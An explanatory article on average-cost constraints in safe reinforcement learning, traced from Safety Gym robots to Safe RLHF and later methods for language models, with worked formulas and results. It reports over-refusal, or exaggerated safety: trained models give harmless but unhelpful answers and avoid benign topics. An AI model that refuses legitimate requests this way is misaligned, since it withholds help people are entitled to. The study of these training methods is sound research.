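# Average-cost limits from robot safe reinforcement learning and the harms of language models

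## Background: learning under a limit on average cost

In safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers train a system to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. They developed its modern methods largely on simulated robots. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University applied the approach to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They trained a model to be helpful while keeping a learned score of its harmfulness below a threshold. As was already standard for robots, the threshold applies to the average score over many answers, so a single answer can exceed it.

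### The constrained problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the task is going. The agent chooses actions using a rule called the policy, which usually gives a probability for each possible action in each state. In modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. Training adjusts the network to raise the average total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

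In one task from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, a small robot moves across a flat floor towards a goal. It receives reward for approaching and reaching the goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Circles on the floor mark hazards, which the robot can drive through. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced the suite, assigns a cost of 1 for every step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 for every other step. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random between episodes. The paper sets the cost limit at 25 per episode.

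The designer could have subtracted a penalty for each hazard step from the reward instead of setting a budget. Ray and colleagues argue against this because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. The robot learns to drive through hazards if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A person can state a budget of 25 steps directly.

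A task of this kind, with a reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep under a limit, is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. With rewards r, costs c, an episode of T steps and a budget b, the problem reads:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ b

E is the expected value, the average over all possible episodes, which vary because the layouts and the policy's actions are random. For the robot, T is 1,000 and b is 25. In many papers the episode never ends, and rewards and costs are multiplied by a constant discount factor below 1 for each step that passes, which keeps the totals finite. If there are several costs, each has its own limit.

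The second half of the formula is an expected-cost constraint, or average limit. It restricts the average cost across episodes, not the cost of any single episode. A robot that spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode meets the limit, and so does one that spends 250 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine.

The framework predates its use in robotics. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave it a unified treatment, with examples in which an engineer must trade off delay, loss and throughput. Linear programming finds the best policy exactly if the system is small and its behaviour is known, but a robot with continuous movements is far too large a system for that. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced a method for policies computed by neural networks, motivated by the example of a factory robot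 arm that could injure people working near it. The method keeps each new policy close to the previous one so that the change in expected cost is predictable. The paper proves an upper bound on how far a single update could overshoot the limit, and presents the method as the first general-purpose one for learning under such limits that nearly satisfies the constraints at every update.

### The Lagrange multiplier

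A different method has proved more common, and Dai and colleagues use it too. It turns the limit into a price. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and the agent trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. The designer does not fix λ in advance. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average cost and moves λ in proportion to the overshoot:

new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − b), or zero if that is negative

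Here η is a step size. In an example with invented hazard counts, η is 0.02 and the robot's budget is 25. At first λ is 0, so hazards carry no penalty, and the robot averages 65 hazard steps per episode. That is 40 over budget, so λ rises by 0.02 × 40, to 0.8. Each hazard step now subtracts 0.8 from the reward, and after more training the average falls to 35. That is still 10 over budget, so λ rises by 0.2, to 1.0. After the next round the average is 20, which is 5 under budget, so λ drops by 0.1, to 0.9. The smaller penalty leaves the robot a little freer to take direct routes.

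*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version that trains the policy until it is nearly optimal for the current λ before updating λ again. This takes a lot of computation, so practical implementations usually update both together, with the policy changing faster than λ.

Ray and colleagues compared methods on 18 Safety Gym tasks and found that the multiplier kept to the budget better than constrained policy optimisation did. They scaled the results so that an ordinary algorithm that ignored cost scored 1 on both reward and overshoot. Constrained policy optimisation scored 0.78 on reward and 0.59 on overshoot. Adding a multiplier to the ordinary algorithm cut its reward to 0.24 and its overshoot to 0.03. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, which first has to learn to walk, the same combination nearly kept to the budget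 but earned almost no reward.

### Why researchers limit the average

Much of the appeal of limiting the average cost is that the expected cost of an episode is the sum of the expected costs of its steps. The penalised task is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with r − λc in place of r at each step, and any existing algorithm can work on it unchanged. A limit on the cost of the worst episode cannot be split into steps in this way.

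Averages are also easy to estimate. The experimenter runs some episodes, counts the hazard steps and divides by the number of episodes. For their simpler robots, Ray and colleagues ran 30 episodes, or 30,000 steps, between updates.

The remaining reason is mathematical, as a small example shows. Suppose a robot can take a detour that avoids every hazard and earns a reward of 20 per episode, or a shortcut that earns 30 but includes 50 steps in hazards. Each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the average cost per episode must not exceed 25. Always taking the shortcut would break this limit, but the robot can take it half the time and earn more than it would by always taking the detour. The best policy therefore picks one of the two routes at random, with equal probability, before each episode. Its average reward is 25 and its average cost is exactly 25.

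Now replace the limit with a price, and for each λ find the highest possible value of

average reward − λ × (average cost − 25)

At λ = 0 the highest value is 30, from the shortcut. At λ = 0.4 it is also 30, but from the detour, because the formula adds a credit for unused budget. At λ = 0.2 both routes give 25. Each of these values is an upper bound on the reward that any policy can earn within the limit. The lowest bound is 25, which is also the coin toss's reward. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward within the limit. Here it is zero, so searching over values of λ finds that best reward exactly. If the designer ruled out coin tosses, the best permitted reward would be the detour's 20 and the gap would be 5.

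Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the limits with room to spare, as the detour does (Slater's condition). This needed proof because the problem is not convex, and in non-convex problems the bound often differs from the true optimum. Their proof extends the coin toss. It describes a policy by the discounted share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these shares, and blending the shares of two policies always gives the shares of some policy. A blend of two budgets therefore allows at least the same blend of the best rewards under each budget, which is why the gap is zero.

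The theorem applies to discounted tasks that never end, when the policy can take any form. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap is at most proportional to the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. They acknowledged that commonly used networks often output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, and so cannot imitate every policy. In their test, an agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. (A limit on a probability is also a limit on an average cost, if crossing the unsafe bridge costs 1 and everything else costs 0.) The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best route exactly for each λ. It shrank more slowly when they instead took a single approximate training step for each λ.

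Knowing the right multiplier is not enough to determine the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the theorem makes the constrained problem seem no harder than the ordinary one, apart from the search for that multiplier. At λ = 0.2, however, the shortcut, the detour and every mixture of them score the same, so a robot that always took the shortcut would look optimal while using twice its budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a research blog post, makes the same point for the general case and traces the problem to the need for randomisation. Without limits, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises, but under an average limit the best policy may have to. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than one that never randomises. The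 robot has one limit, so it needs to choose between two actions by chance in only one place.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A simple program can count the steps a simulated robot spends inside a hazard, because the hazard's position is known. No such program can measure whether an answer is helpful, so developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns the reward from people's judgements.

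Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, set out the usual stages. Developers start from a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. They then collect preference pairs: for one prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. From these pairs they train a reward model, a network that gives any prompt and response a score R. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

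probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training sets the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change these probabilities, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

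In the last stage the language model becomes the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is one complete response, which the reward model scores. Training maximises

average R − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. A policy free to move anywhere could find responses that score well and that no person would like.

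Ray and colleagues had already said that the techniques for learning a reward from human data could also be used to learn a cost. Dai and colleagues did this for language models, training a second network to score harmfulness and setting a limit on its average score. They believed their work was the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Five of them also co-wrote *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a safe reinforcement learning benchmark for robots that appeared the same year and is cited by newer benchmarks such as *CRAX* (2026).

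In the hazard task, every unsafe step counts the same, unsafe steps are common enough to measure in a few dozen episodes, and nobody is trying to make the robot enter a hazard. Even there, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. A language model may give a dangerous answer only once in a hundred thousand conversations, but that answer may do more damage than all the rude ones together, and some users will work hard to get it. Does a limit on average cost suit these harms, and if not, what kind of limit would?

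## How Safe RLHF limits average harm

Dai and colleagues first formulated the problem as requiring every response to be harmless. They replaced this with a limit on average cost because they saw no straightforward way to train a model for the stricter requirement.

### Labels and rankings

Safe RLHF trains a model in three rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers sample three to six different responses to each prompt from the latest version of the model. Annotators then label each response, read together with its prompt, as safe or unsafe. Their guidelines list 14 categories of harm: hate speech and offensive language; discrimination; violence; financial and property crime; privacy violation; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying; sexual content; controversial political topics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime;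 self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Because the label has only two values, a vulgar insult and help with a terrorist attack receive the same label.

Next, the annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers in full. The full answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

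An annotator who gives a single overall verdict must weigh helpfulness against harm, and people weigh them differently. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single verdict, annotators agreed with one another 61.7% of the time. When they asked for separate rankings, annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. The researchers also checked a sample of the annotators' work and approved at least 90% of the separate rankings but less than 80% of the single verdicts.

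### The reward model and the cost model

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model. Both start as copies of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, whose final layer the researchers replace with one that outputs a single number. The reward model learns from comparisons alone, so its zero has no meaning. The cost model needs a meaningful zero, because a threshold has to refer to something. Dai and colleagues therefore train it on the safety labels as well. For each pair of responses, training minimises

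−log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ × C(better))

Here C is the cost, "worse" is the response that annotators ranked as more harmful, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The labels s₁ and s₂ belong to the worse and the better response, and each is +1 for unsafe or −1 for safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry comparison, which pushes the worse response's cost above the better one's. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the border of safety and has a cost of 0.

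Both kinds of data mattered. When the researchers used the raw output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less. Without the labels, they could not tell whether the model was over the limit, so they had no basis for adjusting the multiplier.

On test data, the cost model put 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but its successors managed only 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The fall coincided with the first use of prompts from red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but Dai and colleagues do not explain it. The cost models were less accurate at ranking, correctly identifying the more harmful of two responses 74% to 76% of the time.

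### From every response to the average

With the two scores in place, Dai and colleagues state what they want from the model. For a prompt x and a response y, their equation 9 reads:

maximise E[R(x, y)]  subject to  C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

R is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and the model's responses to them. The average applies only to helpfulness. Every response must satisfy the safety constraint, so a model that gives one harmful answer in a million violates it.

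Dai and colleagues say only that guaranteeing safety for all potential responses is hard with reinforcement learning. There are at least three obstacles. First, a language model ordinarily gives every token some probability, so any harmful text has some chance of appearing. Training can reduce that chance but not eliminate it. Second, training uses only sampled responses, so a harmful response that is never sampled provides no direct signal. Third, a separate limit for each prompt and response would need its own multiplier, and there are far too many possible texts for that.

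Their equation 10 puts an average in place of the per-response constraint:

maximise E[R(x, y)]  subject to  E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses the margin d. The constraint can be rewritten as E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d, which limits the average cost to at most −d. This is the expected-cost constraint of robot safe reinforcement learning, with a prompt and its response in place of an episode. It needs only one multiplier, and a sample of responses is enough to check it.

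Safe RLHF calls the new problem a surrogate for the old one. If d is zero, any model that satisfies equation 9 also satisfies equation 10. The reverse does not hold, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. If d is 3, neither condition implies the other. A model whose every response costs −1 satisfies equation 9, yet its average is 2 points over the threshold of −3. Training would raise the multiplier and push this model towards lower costs, even though the cost model rates none of its answers as harmful.

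Dai and colleagues introduced d to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly, through the limit on average cost. A lower average usually means fewer harmful responses, because the model has to shift probability towards low-cost ones. The formula contains no probability of harm, and the researchers do not derive −3 or any other threshold from a rate of harm they would accept.

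### Training with a moving price

The language model then trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. The reward and cost models score only complete responses, so both scores arrive at the last token. PPO works with a weighted combination of the two:

(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

The division keeps the weights adding up to 1. At λ = 1, helpfulness and harmlessness count equally, and at λ = 4 harmlessness has 80% of the weight. Dai and colleagues also apply the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, split equally between the reward and the cost so that its overall weight does not depend on λ. They also add a term that continues the model's earlier training on examples of instructions and responses.

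After each update of the language model, λ changes according to how far the average cost is from the threshold:

new λ = old λ × exp(α × old λ × (average cost + d))

The constant α is a step size. Suppose that λ is 0.5, α is 0.04 and the threshold is −3, as at the start of the second round. If the average cost is 2, the model is 5 points over the limit and λ rises by about 10%, to 0.55. If the average cost is −8, the model is 5 points under the limit and λ falls to 0.45. This rule multiplies λ by a positive number, so λ stays positive, whereas the simpler rule described for the robot adds or subtracts an amount and can bring λ to exactly zero. But λ changes slowly once it is small. At λ = 0.05, being 5 points over the limit would raise λ by only 1%.

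The average cost in the formula is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. Training never measures the exact expectation in equation 10, and a harmful answer affects λ only through its contribution to this average.

The main settings changed between rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
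| Cost model's accuracy on safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Each round also trained a new cost model on new data, so the −3 in the second round and the −3 in the third refer to scores from different cost models.

### Results in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, often to the same prompt. Their evaluation set combined prompts they designed around the 14 harm categories, prompts from open-source datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming.

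Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to these prompts to be harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, they judged 2.45% harmful. The researchers also compared models in pairs and converted the results into Elo scores, ratings used in chess in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. When humans judged, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B in helpfulness and 238 points higher in harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with those leads. When GPT-4 judged, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

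The gain in helpfulness should be treated with some caution. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that the Safe RLHF study used the same red-teaming prompts to judge both helpfulness and safety. On such prompts, a safe model is likely to be rated as helpful too. In their early tests, the second-round Safe RLHF model received higher helpfulness ratings than they thought it deserved, so they switched to harmless everyday prompts for measuring helpfulness. They also say that Safe RLHF often produces exaggerated safety, meaning harmless but unhelpful answers.

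To test whether the moving multiplier helped, Dai and colleagues also trained models with R − νC, fixing the weight ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still preferred Safe RLHF's responses. Ordinary RLHF, trained on single overall judgments of the first round's responses, made the model notably more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

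This is good evidence of how an average limit affects typical behaviour. The model went from giving harmful answers to half of a difficult set of prompts to rarely doing so, and human judges confirmed the change without relying on the cost model. The evidence is much weaker for rare or severe harm. The 2.45% figure counts mild and grave failures together, so it does not show whether the worst answers became less frequent at the same rate as the rest. The experiment did not compare the average limit with a per-response constraint or a limit on the worst responses, so it could not show whether another kind of limit would have done better. The method also covered only single exchanges, and Dai and colleagues recommended adding checks before and after the model responds.

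By the third round, the model was safe enough that, according to the researchers, training tended to maintain its harmlessness rather than increase it much further. They present this as an advantage because it avoids making the model needlessly unhelpful. It also means that the limit creates less pressure to remove the remaining harmful answers once the average is low enough.

### Later methods that keep the average

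PPO is expensive and often unstable, and much of the later work replaces it while keeping the limit on expected cost. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Wachi and colleagues, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, all build on the same mathematical result. If λ is fixed and β is the price of moving away from the starting model, the best policy gives each response the probability

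(starting model's probability) × exp((R − λC) / β) / Z

where Z is a number for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula picks out a single best policy for each λ. Ties like the robot's, between the shortcut and the detour, cannot arise, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model removes them. At the right λ, the formula therefore gives the solution to the constrained problem itself. In theory, a fixed weight of the right size would do as well as a moving multiplier. Safe RLHF's win over seven fixed weights is thus evidence that the multiplier is a good way to find a weight and train with it. It is not evidence that a limit on the average can reach a balance that no fixed weight can.

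The formula multiplies a harmful response's probability by a factor that shrinks as the cost rises but never reaches zero, and a high reward can cancel the reduction. For example, if λ = 0.6, a refusal with reward 0 and cost −5 has a combined score of 3, while a harmful answer with reward 7 and cost 5 has a score of 4. If the starting model was equally likely to give either, the new model will favour the harmful answer. Such a policy can still be optimal if enough other responses keep the average cost down.

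Liu and colleagues obtain the formula's policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. They use R − λC to choose the preferred response in each pair, train on the newly labeled pairs, and then adjust λ. They compared their models, which are based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to the first-round Safe RLHF model on 2,000 prompts, using five responses per prompt. The limit on average cost was 0, and the Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −11.64 and an average reward of 0.39. Their preferred model, with λ = 0.4, had an average cost of −0.58 and an average reward of 4.26.

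Liu and colleagues count this as a success, which it is by the terms of the problem, because the second model earns more reward and still meets the limit. But it earned the extra reward with an average cost close to that limit. Better optimisation under an average limit can therefore produce a more harmful model than a cruder method would. Costs also varied widely around the mean, with a reported spread of ±16.70 for the preferred model and ±10.14 for the Safe RLHF model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their objective focuses on expected cost and puts less emphasis on variance.

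Wachi and colleagues reverse the sign of the limit, so the average safety score must be at least a chosen number. Because the exponential of a sum is the product of two exponentials, they can train a model for helpfulness first and safety afterwards, and in theory get the same policy as training for both at once. They avoid updating λ during training because measurements of a language model's performance are noisy and repeated training is slow. Instead, they train one helpful model and one very cautious model and average their weights in different proportions. Several of their models, trained from the same Alpaca-7B as Safe RLHF, beat the Safe RLHF model on both helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge.

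*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the average form, for models that take images as well as text. It restates the requirement that every response cost at most 0, then trains with the same Lagrangian as Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost, without discussing the change. Ji and colleagues found that the ordinary multiplier update could make a model collapse, so they put a ceiling on λ. In their training run, λ rose quickly to the ceiling and stayed there, then oscillated while the average cost hovered near the threshold, and finally fell to zero. A ceiling makes training steadier but weakens the limit, because the model can keep exceeding the threshold if staying below it requires a larger λ than the ceiling allows. Their annotators also graded unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe, but Ji and colleagues used these grades to train a separate model that screens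 prompts and responses, and the limit still applied to a single cost score.

Chittepu and colleagues apply the limit without retraining the language model. In the version their theory covers, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a program picks the one with the highest R − λC. They find λ beforehand from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. The search is simple because the average cost under the formula's policy never rises as λ increases. They describe the result as a soft constraint inherited from Safe RLHF. In their comparison, Safe RLHF's full training gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

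In their tests on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, λ rose sharply as the limit tightened. When the program chose among 20 responses by reward alone, the average cost was −3.50. A threshold of −4 required a λ of 0.6, and a threshold of −4.5 required 17.4. No λ was large enough to meet a threshold of −5, because the program could choose only among responses the model generated.

Chittepu and colleagues chose a limit of −4 for the Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model of the same size. They explain that the Llama model already had a low average cost before any safety training, so a stricter limit suited it, whereas the Qwen model needed a more permissive one. They therefore based each limit on what the model could achieve rather than on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

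## What one unit of cost measures

A developer can base a threshold on acceptable harm only if each unit of cost measures a known quantity. For the robot, one unit is one step in a hazard, so the cost is never negative, and 50 units are twice as many steps as 25. A Safe RLHF cost is a score that doesn't count anything. It can be negative, and a response with a cost of 6 is not twice as harmful as one with a cost of 3.

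### A score of certainty

The meaning of the score follows from the loss that trains the cost model. Consider only the part that uses the safety labels, and suppose that annotators label a fraction p of responses of a certain kind harmful and the rest harmless. If the model gives these responses a cost of C, the average loss is

−p log σ(C) − (1 − p) log σ(−C)

The slope of this expression with respect to C is σ(C) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(C) = p. Solving for C gives

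C = log(p / (1 − p))

The cost C is the log-odds of a harmful label, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of "harmful" and the chance of "harmless". Each extra unit of cost therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Dai and colleagues interpret the cost similarly, treating σ(C) as the probability that a response is more harmful than their imaginary borderline response.

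| Cost | Implied probability of a harmful label |
|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% |
| −3 | 4.7% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 6 | 99.75% |
| 12 | 99.9994% |

The score therefore reflects how sure annotators would be that a response is harmful, not how much damage it could do. If every annotator would call both unsafe, the labels raise the cost of a vulgar insult as much as the cost of working instructions for a nerve agent. If the instructions are so technical that only half the annotators recognise the danger, the cost of the instructions settles near 0, well below the cost of the insult.

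The harmlessness rankings add some information about degree, but they too measure agreement among annotators. A gap of 3 points between two responses means annotators would pick the same one as worse about 95% of the time, whether it is slightly or vastly worse. Annotators also compare only responses to the same prompt, so nobody compares the insult with the nerve agent. The log-odds reading is approximate, both because of the rankings and because Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on large scores in the second and third rounds, which pulls every cost towards zero.

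Some evidence suggests that the score also follows severity. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset of labelled responses from the same university, asked annotators to grade how safe responses were. Lower grades meant worse responses, and grades of 3 or lower meant unsafe. The cost model's scores tracked these grades, and a cost of zero correctly fell between grades 3 and 4. This is probably because grossly harmful answers are also easy to recognise. But an average depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, and a few grades cannot show whether an answer a thousand times worse receives a cost close to a thousand times higher.

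### Why an average of −3 does not mean 4.7%

A single response with a cost of −3 has an implied 4.7% chance of a harmful label. It is tempting to read a threshold of −3 as a limit of 4.7% on harmful responses, but the average of the costs does not determine the average of the probabilities. Consider two invented models, each with ten responses:

| | Costs | Average cost | Average probability of a harmful label |
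|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | nine at −6, one at +12 | −4.2 | 10.2% |
| Model Q | ten at −3 | −3.0 | 4.7% |

P looks safer than Q by average cost, although it is about twice as likely to give a harmful answer. With a threshold of −3, Q is exactly at the limit and P is 1.2 points below it. Training would therefore lower λ for P, weakening the penalty on harm for the model that produces more of it.

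The reversal happens because the curve relating cost to probability flattens at both ends. Moving a response from −3 to −6 lowers the average cost as much as moving one from +1.5 to −1.5, but the first change reduces the chance of a harmful label by 4.5 percentage points and the second by 64. Making nine safe responses even safer lowers P's average cost enough to offset its one harmful response. In a more extreme case, half of a model's responses have a cost of −16 and the other half have a cost of +10. The average is also −3, yet half the responses are almost certainly harmful.

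Averaging σ(C) instead of C would put P and Q in the right order. A limit of 0.05 would then allow at most 5% of responses to be harmful on average, if the estimated probabilities are accurate.

### A replacement cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use a probability of this kind as the cost in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Their cost model is a classifier that gives each response a score between 0 and 1. They built it by retraining the last six layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe. The examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training, and harmless answers that contain alarming words. A response counts as unsafe if its content could help someone do harm, whatever the user intended.

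Pandit and colleagues make two criticisms of the original cost model. The first is that rankings could outweigh labels. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the rankings could give a safe response a cost above zero merely because another response was even safer. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and a second safe response, which annotators always rank as more harmful, ends up at about +0.1.

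The example does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues printed, which repeats the label terms in every comparison. Under that loss, the second response's cost settles where σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), so C = −0.45, which is on the safe side of zero however many comparisons there are. The criticism still holds in a weaker form, because a cost of −0.45 implies a 39% chance of a harmful label for a response that annotators always labelled safe.

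The second criticism is that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to words more than to meaning. In one test, a user asked how a character in a book could realistically pick a lock. The response said this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored the response 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the new classifier scored it close to 0. The cost model also scored 0.70 for a refusal that described social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) as dangerous and unethical.

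Pandit and colleagues then trained their classifier on Safe RLHF's own training data and compared the two cost models on 1,000 examples from its test set:

| | Safe responses marked unsafe | Unsafe responses marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 422 of 466 | 0 of 534 |
| New classifier | 22 of 466 | 8 of 534 |

These counts give the original model an overall accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues reported 84.5% to 95.6% for the same kind of judgement, and Pandit and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have used another version of the model or another cut-off. The cut-off could matter a lot, because in one table of four examples the original model's scores all lie between 0.68 and 0.84, including the one for the only answer that humans judged unsafe.

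If the new figures are right, the original cost model's errors mostly make training too cautious. Safe responses with positive costs raise the average cost, which raises λ, and the language model learns to avoid harmless topics. For rare and severe harm, marking an unsafe response as safe is the more serious error. On 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the original cost model marked 94 as safe, and human experts judged 8 of those unsafe. The new classifier marked 786 as safe, and the experts judged 72 of those unsafe. The experts agreed with about 91% of each model's "safe" labels, but the new classifier marked nine times as many unsafe responses as safe.

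Pandit and colleagues also changed the training objective. They maximise

average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

where d is now the limit itself and λ stays fixed, at 20 in their main experiments. The penalty disappears once the average is within the limit, so a model earns nothing for unused budget. They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. (The printed proof needs rewards that are never negative. If rewards run from −R_max to R_max, λ must be twice as large.) The method's name refers to this guarantee, which concerns the average of the cost model's scores. Pandit and colleagues say plainly that it does not cover individual responses.

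The researchers tested the new cost model and the new objective separately and together. The table gives the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe, on the researchers' own prompts and on 200 jailbreak prompts from the public set JailbreakBench.

| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
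| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, produced the same ordering on JailbreakBench. On both sets of prompts, changing the score helped more than changing the objective, which is good evidence that the cost model had been limiting Safe RLHF. It is weaker evidence against using rankings, because the new classifier also started from a model with safety training and learned from jailbreak examples, and either could explain part of the gain. In Dai and colleagues' comparison, a plain classifier did worse than a model trained on both rankings and labels.

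The size of the penalty mattered too. With λ at 30, every response in one test fell on the safe side, but many borderline answers became much less helpful. The thresholds are harder to interpret because Pandit and colleagues list them as −0.4 and −0.5, although their cost cannot be negative. If these values are meant literally, the average cost always exceeds the limit, so the penalty never switches off and training amounts to putting a fixed weight on cost. If the minus sign is instead left over from Safe RLHF's notation, the limit is an average harm probability of 40% or 50%. A model could meet such a limit while answering four prompts in ten harmfully, so the good results would owe little to the threshold.

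A probability of harm is easier to interpret than log-odds, but the insult and the nerve agent both still score nearly 1. Pandit and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest severity scales as future work.

### If cost measured severity

Supporters of average limits can accept all of this and still defend the average. In their view, the fault lies in what researchers have chosen to average. Expected value is a standard way to compare risks, and it takes rare disasters into account as long as their size is part of the calculation. Suppose a model has a one in ten million chance of causing a harm of size 1,000,000 and a 1% chance of causing a harm of size 1:

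rare harm: 1,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.1

common harm: 1 × 0.01 = 0.01

The rare harm contributes ten times as much as the common one. If the limit on expected harm were 0.05, the rare harm would exceed it on its own, and training would concentrate on removing that harm. If both harms instead had a log-odds cost of 6, because annotators would recognise either with near certainty, the common harm would contribute 0.06 to the average and the rare one 0.0000006. The averaging is the same in both cases, so the change in scores alone reverses which harm contributes more.

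This defence is right that an average limit ignores severity only if the score does. But someone has to assign the scores, and their ratios have to be meaningful, so that one harm scored 1,000,000 really is as bad as a million harms scored 1.

### Grading harm in practice

PKU-SafeRLHF is the most direct attempt to collect such judgements for language models. Humans and an AI system together labelled its 265,000 prompt-response pairs, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm causes slight discomfort or limited social impact, breaks no law, and needs only simple personal measures to address. Moderate harm may injure or kill individuals and requires a government or professional agency to step in. Severe harm affects groups, may involve mass casualties or large economic or environmental losses, and requires national or international resources for recovery.

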